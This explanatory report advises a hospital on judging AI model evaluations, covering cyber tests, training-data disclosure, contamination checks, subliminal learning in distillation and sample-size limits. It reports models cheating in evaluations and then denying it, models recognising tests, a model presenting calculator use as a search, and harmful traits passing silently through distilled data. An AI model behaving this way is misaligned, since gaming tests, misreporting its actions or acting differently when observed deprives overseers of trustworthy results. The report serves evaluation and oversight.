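The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards before the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Each of these three conditions affects the hospital's conclusions differently.

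Whether the hospital can rely on results from tests run with the safeguards off depends on what it wants to know. Suppose it worries that a patient could use its message tool to plan an attack on someone else. The public version of the model has safeguards against this, and the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that its results do not reflect how the model performs with them on. The hospital learns that the safeguards matter a great deal, because the model has the ability they are meant to block, but it does not learn how well they work. If the hospital's security staff instead want to know what attackers may soon be able to do to the hospital, the institute ran the right test, because attackers look for ways around safeguards and may later get a model of similar ability that has none.

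The test had no defenders, so its result is harder to apply to a well-guarded network. The median time was 15 hours, long enough that a competent team might notice the intruder and shut it out. The test could not measure how often that would happen. A hospital with no security staff on duty at night or at weekends is closer to the conditions of the test than a bank with a team on every shift.

The setup error is the most awkward condition because it was unintended. If the models' successful routes all relied on the extra access, the test measured only the later part of an attack, and getting in from the outside might be much harder. If the models barely used that access, the error hardly matters. A reader should check the technical report for how much the models used the access before repeating that the model can break into a hardened network unaided. The institute deserves credit for disclosing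 the error, since readers could not have inferred it from a perfect score.

The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release, so a deployer has to ask whether OpenAI changed anything afterwards. A score of 11 out of 11 finished runs excludes any runs that did not finish. The deployer needs to know whether those ended because the model gave up, which is a failure, or because of something like a server crash, which is no evidence about the model. Even 12 successes out of 12 don't show that a model will always succeed, since one that fails one time in five would still produce that record about 7% of the time.

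The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol are weaker evidence than the successes of the other two models, because one success proves that a model can do a task under the stated conditions, while repeated failures show only that it did not do the task with the tools, budget and amount of elicitation used. A deployer should therefore be cautious about treating GPT-5.6 Sol as harmless based on these results, especially if it plans to give the model better tools than the institute did.

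These results are relevant to what the hospital lets GPT-6.2 Astra access, though they don't measure how well it sorts messages. A tool that reads a message and returns one of three labels doesn't need access to the rest of the network, and after these results it would be hard to justify giving it any.

### Comparing several models on the same tasks

Each developer picks its own tests and conditions, so a deployer can rarely compare two developers' scores directly. An outside body that gives several models the same tasks and scores them by the same rules removes much of this problem. It can also publish results that a developer might prefer to leave out.

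The institute has done this for cheating, which it defines as taking a shortcut to the goal that the task's rules forbid or that lies outside the task's scope. It found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, according to the AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* lists rates from its cyber tests, with 475 runs for each model:

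| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |

When the testers asked afterwards, most of the models would not admit doing anything wrong. So a deployer can't rely on asking the model to find out whether it cheated, and a developer that relied on its models' own accounts would under-report cheating.

The ranking deserves less weight than the finding that all the models cheated. With 475 runs per model, chance alone could easily produce the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 is probably real, but it was measured on one type of task, in which the model searches for a hidden piece of text inside a computer system. The hospital's task offers fewer shortcuts, though it would offer more if the hospital let the model close messages itself and judged it by how quickly the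 queue emptied. The model could then clear the queue by labelling every message administrative. The hospital can't use the cyber tests to predict how often a model would do that.

Cheating also affects how a deployer should read other scores, since a model that finds the answer key appears to have solved the problem. Suppose a developer reports that its model completed 60% of a set of tasks, and the model cheated in 12% of the runs. If the developer counted all of those runs as successes, the model completed only 48% without cheating. The developer should therefore report whether anyone looked for cheating and how they handled the runs where they found it. NIST, the US standards agency, looked for cheating and found agents that had solved tasks with information they would not have had in the real setting the test imitated. It checked each detected case by hand but warns that its review of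 the transcripts may have missed others.

Even an independent evaluation can test models under unequal conditions. TechInformed describes a government evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3 failed all 41 tasks that involved taking control of the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, while the strongest models in the comparison succeeded on an average of 20. The evaluators had disabled the US models' safeguards, which are on in the public versions. They also gave Kimi K3 only some of the tests because of how it was hosted, so its overall estimate had a wider margin of error. The comparison is a reasonable guide to which models are most capable at this work, but a poor guide to which model's public version would most help an attacker, because Moonshot has since released Kimi K3's weights and anyone who has them can try to train the safeguards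 away.

### When the model can tell that it is a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make the model behave differently in tests than in real use, even if the testers do everything right. Tests often have tidier questions than real use, obviously invented names, and a dangerous option within easy reach. A model trained on a lot of text about AI testing can recognize these cues.

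Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models could tell whether a prompt or transcript came from a test or from real use, using 1,000 examples from 61 datasets. They scored the answers by AUROC, which here is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.0. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and human judges scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of agents carrying out long tasks than on ordinary chats. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), an expert review backed by about 30 governments, says that it has since become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment.

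The study by Needham and colleagues measured whether models recognise tests, not whether they behave differently in them. Recognising a test doesn't give a model knowledge it lacks, so evaluation awareness probably does little to distort a triage score, where the model has no obvious reason to do better or worse on purpose. It is a bigger problem for claims about conduct, such as that a model follows its instructions when nobody checks, or that it never takes forbidden shortcuts. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass every test of these claims.

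Here a deployer has an advantage over the developer and most auditors. The hospital can run the model on its live messages for a few weeks while nurses continue to sort them by hand, then compare the results. The messages, system prompt and timing are the same as in real use, which removes most of the artificial features that the model could use to distinguish a test from real use. This won't catch behaviour that appears only after something changes, for instance when the hospital starts acting on the model's labels and the consequences appear in the model's input.

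### The Epic sepsis model

In one well-documented case, a vendor's results for a sepsis model did not transfer to hospitals that used it. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large US maker of health records software, sold a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis from their health record and alerted staff when the risk was high. Hundreds of US hospitals used it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that the first version was a regression with static coefficients. It therefore gave a patient's temperature or age the same weight in every hospital.

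Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. An AUROC of 0.8 means that a patient who develops sepsis has an 80% chance of getting a higher score than a patient who doesn't. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, and the model's AUROC was 0.63.

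At the alert threshold that the team examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, nearly one in five. Only 843 of these, about one in eight, involved sepsis. The model caught 33% of the sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709. A later review, *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, repeats the figures of 0.63 and 33%, and gives the share of flagged patients who had sepsis as 12%. Another review, *Transforming sepsis management*, reports about 109 alerts per true case. The two measures are compatible because a patient whose score stays high can set off the alert repeatedly. The number of alerts per case is probably closer to what a nurse experiences during a shift.

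Michigan was one hospital system, and Epic could fairly argue that Michigan's patients might be unusual. Results from other outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. This spread supports local testing more strongly than the Michigan result alone. Epic's figures were too optimistic on average, but a hospital that read only Wong and colleagues might have rejected a model that would have worked tolerably well on its own wards.

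Part of the spread in results comes from how researchers score the model. Many score it once per patient, using the highest risk score from the whole stay. If a doctor suspects sepsis and starts antibiotics at noon, and the score peaks at three o'clock, this method counts the case as one the model detected, even though the doctor had already found it. Scoring every prediction separately, by whether sepsis followed within some number of hours, better matches the purpose of an alert. The same model can look good by the first method and poor by the second. Researchers also define sepsis and its onset differently, which changes which patients count as cases and whether an alert came early enough.

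Epic released a second version in November 2022. It uses a different type of model, adopts a widely accepted international definition of sepsis, and is trained on each hospital's own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* studied 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, a large improvement. It also found that results varied a lot between institutions, and that there were too many alerts, most of them still false. It advised every hospital to validate the model locally. Local training strengthens this advice, because each hospital that adopts the second version gets a newly trained model that differs from the ones tested elsewhere.

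A model with an AUROC of 0.9 can still give mostly false alarms. Suppose a model catches 80% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 15% of other patients. In a hospital where 7% of patients develop sepsis, it will flag about 196 of every 1,000 patients, and 56 of them, or 29%, will have it. In a hospital where 2% develop sepsis, it will flag 163 of every 1,000, and only 16 of them, or 10%, will have it, so nurses there will learn to ignore the alerts sooner. The AUROC is the same in both hospitals because the model is equally good at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it.

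A buyer of the first version could have asked Epic for everything in this table:

| Information | How it would have warned a hospital |
|---|---|
| The share of sepsis cases caught at the recommended alert threshold | An AUROC averages over all thresholds, and a hospital uses one |
| The share of alerts that were correct, and how common sepsis was among the test patients | The hospital could have recalculated the first figure for its own wards |
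| Alerts per ward per day | Staff could have said at once whether they would keep reading them |
| The definition of sepsis and of its starting time | A different definition from the hospital's own makes the scores hard to compare |
| Whether predictions counted after treatment had begun | If they did, some of the successes were cases that doctors had already found |
| Which hospitals and years the data came from | Fixed coefficients fit the patients and habits of those hospitals |
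| Results from anyone outside Epic | Until others had tested the model, the hospital was relying on the seller's figures alone |

The last item would have been the easiest warning to get, because a hospital only has to ask one question and see whether it gets a list of studies in reply. A hospital could have learned from the other answers where to expect problems, but not how large they would be. To measure that, it would have had to compare the model's scores with its own patients' outcomes, as Wong and colleagues did, ideally before nurses received any alerts.

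## What does information about the training data settle?

Wong and colleagues measured how well Epic's sepsis model worked in Michigan without seeing its training data. If a hospital can test a triage model on its own messages in the same way, the model's training data may seem unimportant. Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues argue more generally in *Auditing AI* that an auditor learns more from testing the finished system than from examining its training data, because the same data can produce a hiring system that discriminates and one that doesn't, depending on how the developer uses it. They compare this testing to a safety inspector crash-testing a car. They would still require developers to disclose where their data came from and how they cleaned it, because this encourages care and gives people grounds to contest a decision.

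Whether testing can replace information about the data depends on the question:

| Question | Is a published summary enough? | Does someone need the data itself? | Can tests on the model stand in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model work for our patients and languages? | No, but it suggests what to test first | No | Yes, with query access |
| Had the model seen the test questions? | Only if the test is newer than the data | Yes, to rule it out | Partly, mostly with log-probabilities |
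| Did it learn from personal or copyrighted material? | For broad categories | Yes, for a particular person or work | Rarely |
| Which other models does it descend from? | Yes, if it is true and complete | No, but checking it takes the developer's records | Partly |

### From datasheets to legal summaries

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a standard document for training data, modelled on the datasheets that give the operating limits of electronic components. A dataset's creators would explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, whether the people in it consented, which uses it suits and who maintains it.

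Detailed documentation of training data works well for a dataset such as 10,000 labelled X-rays that one team assembled for one purpose. A large language model learns from trillions of words, mostly from the web, and its developer can't say who wrote each page or whether they agreed to its use for training. Recent laws therefore require only a summary of the training data.

In the EU, the developer of a general-purpose model must publish one, separately from the documents it gives to downstream providers. Open-source models are not exempt. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training, and a completed form should give a reader:

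- the languages in the data, and any regional or demographic features that the developer can readily describe
- the amount of text, images, audio and video, each in one of three ranges
- the latest month in which the developer collected data, and whether training continues on newer data
- the name of every large public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type
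- for pages the developer collected itself, the names of its crawlers (programs that copy web pages), the dates, and the top 10% of web domains by amount of content
- whether the model learned from users' conversations with the developer's AI models, or from its other products
- the model it was built from, if any, and the models whose output it learned from.

The form doesn't require the exact mix of sources or a list of individual works. For licensed data, the developer only has to say whether it has any and what type it is. The size ranges are also very wide. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so two developers could tick the same box even if one used nearly 10,000 times as much text as the other.

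Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 (*Civil Code section 3111*) has required developers of generative AI systems released since 2022 to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, when the developer collected and first used them, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. The languages in the data are not a listed topic. Developers must disclose whether they used synthetic data, but they need not name any other model that generated it.

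California's law covers data processing more fully than the EU form does. It requires developers to disclose whether they cleaned or modified their datasets, and for what purpose. The EU form covers only the steps taken to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content, and explicitly leaves out how the developer selected data to make the model more capable. This omission could matter to the hospital. Suppose two developers start from the same web pages, and one runs a filter that removes badly written text. If the filter treats dialect spellings as mistakes, that developer's model will learn from much less dialect, though both developers can list the same language and sources. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues more generally that these laws reveal what is in a dataset but not the practices, standards and reasons behind it.

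### How much the published summaries contain

Compliance in the EU started slowly. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched exhaustively and found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. They built a method for grading summaries with 242 checks. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of them work, has continued the count. It had found 39 summaries by early August, when the Commission could begin fining developers. Its page *GPAI Training Transparency* now lists 80, of which the lab has graded 64. The page also lists 46 models that, by the lab's preliminary analysis, should have a summary but don't.

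The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. Pleias, a small French developer, got A+ on both for one summary. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and most of the other large developers' summaries got similar grades. The lab designed the grades mainly for people who want to enforce their rights, such as authors, and the usefulness grade measures whether a reader can find and understand the document. A hospital shouldn't use either grade to judge the model itself, including whether it works.

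The reasons for the low grades are more informative. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), no developer had listed the specific websites it crawled, although the form requires this. Most said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but did not say which of its dated versions. Some wording was noncommittal, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a method to filter out illegal content. Google covered families of models in one document despite significant differences in their training. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries, which often showed important differences between related models.

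The lab wrote this in August, and some developers may have improved their summaries since. The lab's current list still includes a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The disclosures under California's law are also broad. OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems into public material, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). A buyer can't use it to tell one OpenAI model from another.

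Even so, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has sued to block the law. It argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak, and that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that these are facts about a product that help people compare systems and see where biases might come from. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, xAI had not identified its trade secrets specifically enough, and its free-speech claim came closest to succeeding. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, so the law remains in force.

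xAI's point about rivals would be a strong objection to a law that required the exact mix of data. It is weaker against summaries as general as OpenAI's, from which a competitor would learn little. The appeal could still matter to deployers, because a broad ruling for xAI might make it harder for US states to require any disclosure about a model, including disclosures that a hospital would find more useful.

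### Patients, languages and dates

The Commission suggests that downstream providers can use the summary to judge how diverse the training data is and take steps against discrimination. This is only a start for the hospital, because the language field, like the documents for downstream providers, can be identical for two models trained on very different amounts of dialect. The hospital couldn't work out the error rate even from the exact amount, because a model may do well on a dialect that resembles the standard language, or badly on one that appears in its training data mostly in song lyrics. The hospital can measure the error rate directly with the 740 labelled messages, so Cen and colleagues are right about this case.

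The date of the newest training data helps a deployer find gaps in what the model was trained on. If the developer stopped collecting data in March and national guidance on a drug changed in May, the model can't have learned the new guidance in training. A hospital using the model can then put the guidance in the system prompt and test whether the model follows it. Without the date, the hospital could find the gap by testing only if someone thought to ask about that drug.

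### Had the model already seen the test?

Contamination is harder to deal with by testing, because a model that scores 91% on questions it has memorised may do much worse on new ones. The developer could search its training data for the test questions and publish the result, but no company in the index by Wan and colleagues did this adequately.

A summary can rule out contamination only if someone wrote the test after the latest month of data collection and didn't reuse older questions. The hospital's own messages are safe because they were never public. They might not stay safe if the hospital sends them through the API and the developer trains on customers' data, so the form's questions about user data are worth checking before each new version.

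For an older public test, an outsider can look for signs of memorisation. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, use the order of the questions. Most tests are published as a file of questions in an arbitrary order. A model that never saw the file has no reason to find that order more likely than any other, while a model that memorised the file does. A simple version of their method has four steps:

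1. Give the model the questions in their published order, and add up the log-probabilities it assigns to each successive token. The total measures how likely the model finds the whole text.
2. Shuffle the questions and compute the total again. Do this for, say, 99 different shuffles.
3. Count how many of the shuffles score at least as high as the published order.
4. Add one to that count and divide by 100. If no shuffle matches the published order, the result is 0.01, which means that an uncontaminated model would do this at most 1% of the time.

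A long test won't fit into the model's input all at once, and scoring thousands of shuffles would take a lot of computation. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the test file into pieces, compare the published order with the average shuffle in each piece, and test whether the published order scores higher overall.

The method requires log-probabilities for text that the auditor supplies. Many commercial APIs provide them only for text that the model generates, or not at all, so the hospital may need the developer's help to run the test. The test also misses some kinds of contamination. When Oren and colleagues planted test sets in the training data of a small model, they reliably detected those that appeared ten or more times but missed those that appeared once. The test would also miss contamination if the developer shuffled the questions before training, or if the model learned the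 answers from a forum where people discussed them one by one. It can therefore provide strong evidence of contamination but only weak evidence of its absence.

With query access alone, the hospital can write new questions of the same type and difficulty and compare the model's scores on the two sets. If the model gets 91% on the published questions and 78% on the new ones, contamination is a likely explanation, though the new questions may be harder. To check, the hospital can give both sets to people who have seen neither. To decide whether to buy the model, it can skip the published test and rely on the score for the new questions.

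### Did it learn from this document?

A patient may want to know whether a developer trained a model on a leaked medical letter, or a publisher may ask the same about its textbook. Neither the EU's form nor California's law requires the developer to answer. The Commission recommends, but doesn't require, that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from a particular website. The AI Office checks whether a developer has filled in the form properly, but doesn't check the training data for individual works.

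Researchers without access to a model's training data have used membership inference to test whether it contains a given text. The simplest version assumes that a model assigns higher probability to text it was trained on than to similar text it wasn't. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried several such tests on the Pythia models, whose training data is public, so they could check the results. In most settings the tests barely beat guessing, with an AUROC below 0.6, which is far too weak for a patient to learn whether their records were in the training data.

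Duan and colleagues offer two explanations. Large models are trained on so much text that each document is usually used only about once, which leaves a faint trace. A new document also shares many phrases with documents in the training data, which makes the two hard to tell apart. They also explain why some earlier results looked better. If a researcher compares documents from before the model's cut-off date with documents from after it, a test can succeed by detecting the date, because newer text mentions newer things.

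Two situations make it easier for an outsider to show that a model trained on particular texts. A publisher with thousands of articles can combine many faint signals that the model trained on them, provided it also has similar unpublished articles for comparison. And a model that reproduces several paragraphs of an obscure letter word for word almost certainly trained on a copy. Failure to reproduce the letter shows very little, though, because models can't recite most of their training data.

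Otherwise someone has to look at the data or at the developer's records of it, which may take a court case. Even then, the two sides may disagree about whether the disclosure is complete. In a copyright case in September 2026, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as training data. The judge told Meta's lawyers that this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

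The argument that only a model's behaviour matters does not apply to these cases. The patient objects to what the developer did with the letter, and that objection holds even if the model never repeats any of the letter.

### When harmless data carries a trait

Developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. This is called distillation, and it is an inexpensive way to give a small model some of a large model's ability. Even if a developer checks the teacher's output and finds nothing wrong with it, training the student on it may not be safe.

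Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Subliminal Learning*. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They filtered out anything that was not a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned a student on about 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student was a copy of the same model without the instruction about owls. It named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and about 60% afterwards.

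Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more worrying trait. This teacher had been trained on insecure computer code, which made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. The student still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

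In these experiments, the student generally picked up the teacher's trait only when both came from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues explained this mathematically. If two models start from the same weights and the first then changes slightly, training the second to imitate any of the first's outputs tends to push its weights in a similar direction. The student therefore becomes more like the teacher overall, even in ways unrelated to numbers.

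Later studies agree that sharing a base model makes the effect much stronger, but disagree about whether it is necessary. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo, two separately developed families of models. A Qwen student that learned from a dog-loving OLMo teacher named dogs 5.2% of the time, down from 10.1% before training. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, looked for smaller effects across many more runs, mostly with Pythia models of 160 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They compared each student with control students that had learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers, and counted the runs in which the student's preference exceeded that of every control:

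| How teacher and student differed | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 97% | 35.3 |
| Order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Size (160 or 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Family (Pythia or OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The last row still shows far more successes than chance would produce, so a shared base model isn't strictly necessary. But the typical rise between families is about a fourteenth of the rise between identical models. The two studies may both be right, because the first tested larger models on only three animals and could easily have missed an effect this small. In a few of Tang and colleagues' runs, the rise was far above the median. In one, the preference rose by 61 points although the models had different starting weights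 and were trained on their data in a different order.

Other work suggests that the effect is unreliable even within a single model. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the original findings but found that the effect's strength varied with the trait and the task, and one model showed almost no effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. LoRA can't be the whole explanation, since Tang and colleagues also saw traits transfer when they trained all of a model's weights. All of these experiments trained the student on one narrow kind of data, whereas a commercial developer would mix in much other material, which might dilute the trait.

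Tang and colleagues generated new lists that matched only how often the biased teacher used each number, with everything else random. These lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Someone who had both the data and the unbiased model's usual output might therefore notice that some numbers were too common, but could not tell from this that the teacher preferred owls.

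Inspecting the training text is even less useful for a newer form of distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies only its probabilities for each next token. Tang and colleagues screened the text for references to the animal, and the student still picked up the preference. A few hundred distinct texts, reused many times, had about 90% of the effect of 20,000. The text came from web pages and the student itself, so an inspector who read all of it would still have missed the teacher's probabilities, which carried the preference.

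### Why the hospital should ask about descent

Suppose a vendor offers the hospital a small triage model, built from an open model and trained on 50,000 messages that a larger model from the same family had sorted. The vendor's doctors read every message and agreed with every label. Their review is good evidence that the labels are right, but the experiments on subliminal learning weaken it as evidence that the small model inherited nothing else from the larger one.

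An inherited trait does harm only if it shows up in what the model does. The hospital can test for that, but it has to know what to test for. Its sample of triage messages would reveal a higher error rate on dialect, but probably not a tendency that appears in one message in 10,000 or only when a patient mentions a particular drug company. If other users have already found that tendency in the larger model, the hospital needs only the larger model's name to know where to look. The name also helps after the purchase. When someone discovers a serious fault in a widely used model, every hospital with a descendant of it should test for the same fault, but a hospital that doesn't know its model's ancestry won't know it needs to.

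Outsiders can sometimes work out whether one model was derived from another. If both models' weights are public, they can compare the weights, because a fine-tuned copy usually stays close to its original. If they can only query the models, they can look for shared quirks, but two models may share quirks because one is a copy of the other, because one was trained on the other's output, or because both were trained on the same web pages.

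It is much easier for the developer to disclose the names, and the EU form has fields for them, though some names can be left out. A developer must name the models whose output it used if those models are on the market, but a general description may be enough for an unreleased model of its own. A vendor that makes only small changes to someone else's model may not count as a developer under the AI Act, and then it doesn't have to publish a summary at all. The hospital should therefore ask the vendor for the name and version of every model it started from or whose output it trained on, and require in the contract that the vendor report any change to that list.

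## What can a deployer learn by querying the model?

If a hospital knows which models its triage tool was derived from, it knows some of the faults to look for. It can look for them with only query access, which every paying customer has. With enough queries and nurses' time, the hospital can measure how often the tool fails on its own patients. If a failure is too rare to appear in the sample, the hospital can still calculate an upper limit on its rate, and researchers have begun to find ways to estimate the rate itself.

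### A test made from the hospital's own messages

The hospital wants to know how the model performs with the hospital's prompt on the mix of messages its patients send, and it cares far more about a missed heart attack than a misfiled question about parking. A public benchmark uses different questions and a different prompt, and it usually counts every mistake equally.

The test messages should be a random sample from several months of real use, including nights, weekends and part of a winter. If staff pick messages from memory, they will get good examples but won't be able to estimate how often the model fails. Whoever writes the prompt should develop it on one part of the sample and keep the rest for the final test, because a prompt tuned on the test messages will do better on them than on new ones.

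The hospital should decide what counts as a failure before it sees any results. Otherwise, it may choose the definition that makes a tool it has already paid for look best. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the second adds failures to refuse, and the widest also adds gibberish. The hospital could similarly count only urgent messages marked routine, then all urgent messages not marked urgent, then every wrong or missing label.

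Two nurses should label each message without seeing the model's answer, and a third can settle disagreements. They only have to label each message once, because software can compare their labels with as many of the model's answers as the hospital wants. Testing several answers to the same message is useful because a language model may answer differently each time.

Breaking the results down by group takes the most planning. Suppose one message in 20 is urgent and four in ten come from dialect speakers. A random sample of 300 messages will contain about 15 urgent ones, perhaps six of them in dialect. To get 300 urgent dialect messages by random sampling, the hospital would have to label about 15,000 messages. Searching the records for patients who went to the emergency department soon after writing takes less work, though it misses urgent cases that happened to end well. The hospital should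 report results on these extra messages separately, because they would distort an overall average.

### How well past conversations predict failures

OpenAI has tried a similar approach on a much larger scale. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four model releases in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They removed the older model's last reply from each conversation and had the new model write its own. They then graded the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tools, and compared the predicted rates with the rates after release.

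OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares predictions from replayed conversations with predictions from a set of difficult prompts, which OpenAI had collected because earlier models misbehaved on them. When the rate of some kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, while the difficult prompts did so in only 7. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The replay's advantage was smaller when rates had changed little. For GPT-5.4, it beat the guess that every rate would stay the same on only 11 of 20 behaviours.

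GPT-5.2 also classified only 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests. This supports using live messages to test a model that might behave differently when tested.

The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product, and fewer to changes in what users asked. So the hospital should test through the same software, prompt and tools it will use after launch, instead of pasting messages into a chat window.

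An auditor who has no users can test the model on public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still good enough to separate common failures from uncommon ones. But the hospital has better data than WildChat, and it can't assume that the developer has tested on data like the hospital's, since the study excluded traffic from the API and from business customers.

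OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A hospital with a few hundred or a few thousand labelled messages will be able to measure only much more common behaviours.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the model fails on a fraction *p* of messages, and the hospital tests *n* messages drawn independently. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the more surprising a clean result becomes. To find the largest *p* that would still give a clean result 5% of the time, set (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and solve:

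*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* this bound is very close to 3/*n*. If the true failure rate were higher than the bound, the test would have had at least a 95% chance of catching a failure.

| Messages tested, no failures | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures at that rate, hospital with 500 messages a day | Failures at that rate, service with a million a day |
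|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 5 a day | 10,000 a day |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 every 2 days | 1,000 a day |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 every 20 days | 100 a day |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 every 200 days | 10 a day |

A test of 300 messages with no failures may be enough when a mistake would waste only a few minutes of someone's time. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the hospital needs about 30,000 messages, which would take one nurse 250 hours to label at half a minute each. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that benchmarks on which models score nearly 100% can fail to distinguish 99.9% from 99.999% reliability, and that measuring failures this rare takes a prohibitive number of queries.

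The *n* in the formula is the number of messages on which the failure could have happened. Only an urgent message can be wrongly marked routine, so if 15 of the 300 messages were urgent, only those 15 test for the failure the hospital fears most. Even if the model marked none of them routine, a failure rate of 18% is still possible.

A single failure raises the limit by more than half. With one failure in 300 messages, the hospital can rule out only rates above about 1.6%, and it would have needed about 475 messages to get the limit back to 1%. If the hospital fixes the prompt, it needs a fresh sample to test it. The new prompt was written with that failure in mind, so a clean run on the same 300 messages is weak evidence about how it handles others.

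### When the limit does not hold

*Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to estimate the number of failures, but only as a first approximation that assumes independent queries and fixed conditions. A hospital's messages can violate these assumptions in several ways.

After launch, the messages patients send may stop resembling the test sample. A new children's clinic might open, or patients might learn that the words "chest pain" get a faster reply and start using them whatever their complaint. The hospital has to keep sampling messages after launch to find out whether a test that was accurate for last year's messages is still accurate.

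Messages from one person tend to resemble each other. If the 300 test messages came from 60 patients, and the model either handles a patient's way of writing or doesn't, the hospital has only 60 independent trials, and the limit is about 5% instead of 1%. Drawing one message per patient avoids the problem, but frequent writers then count for less than they do in real use.

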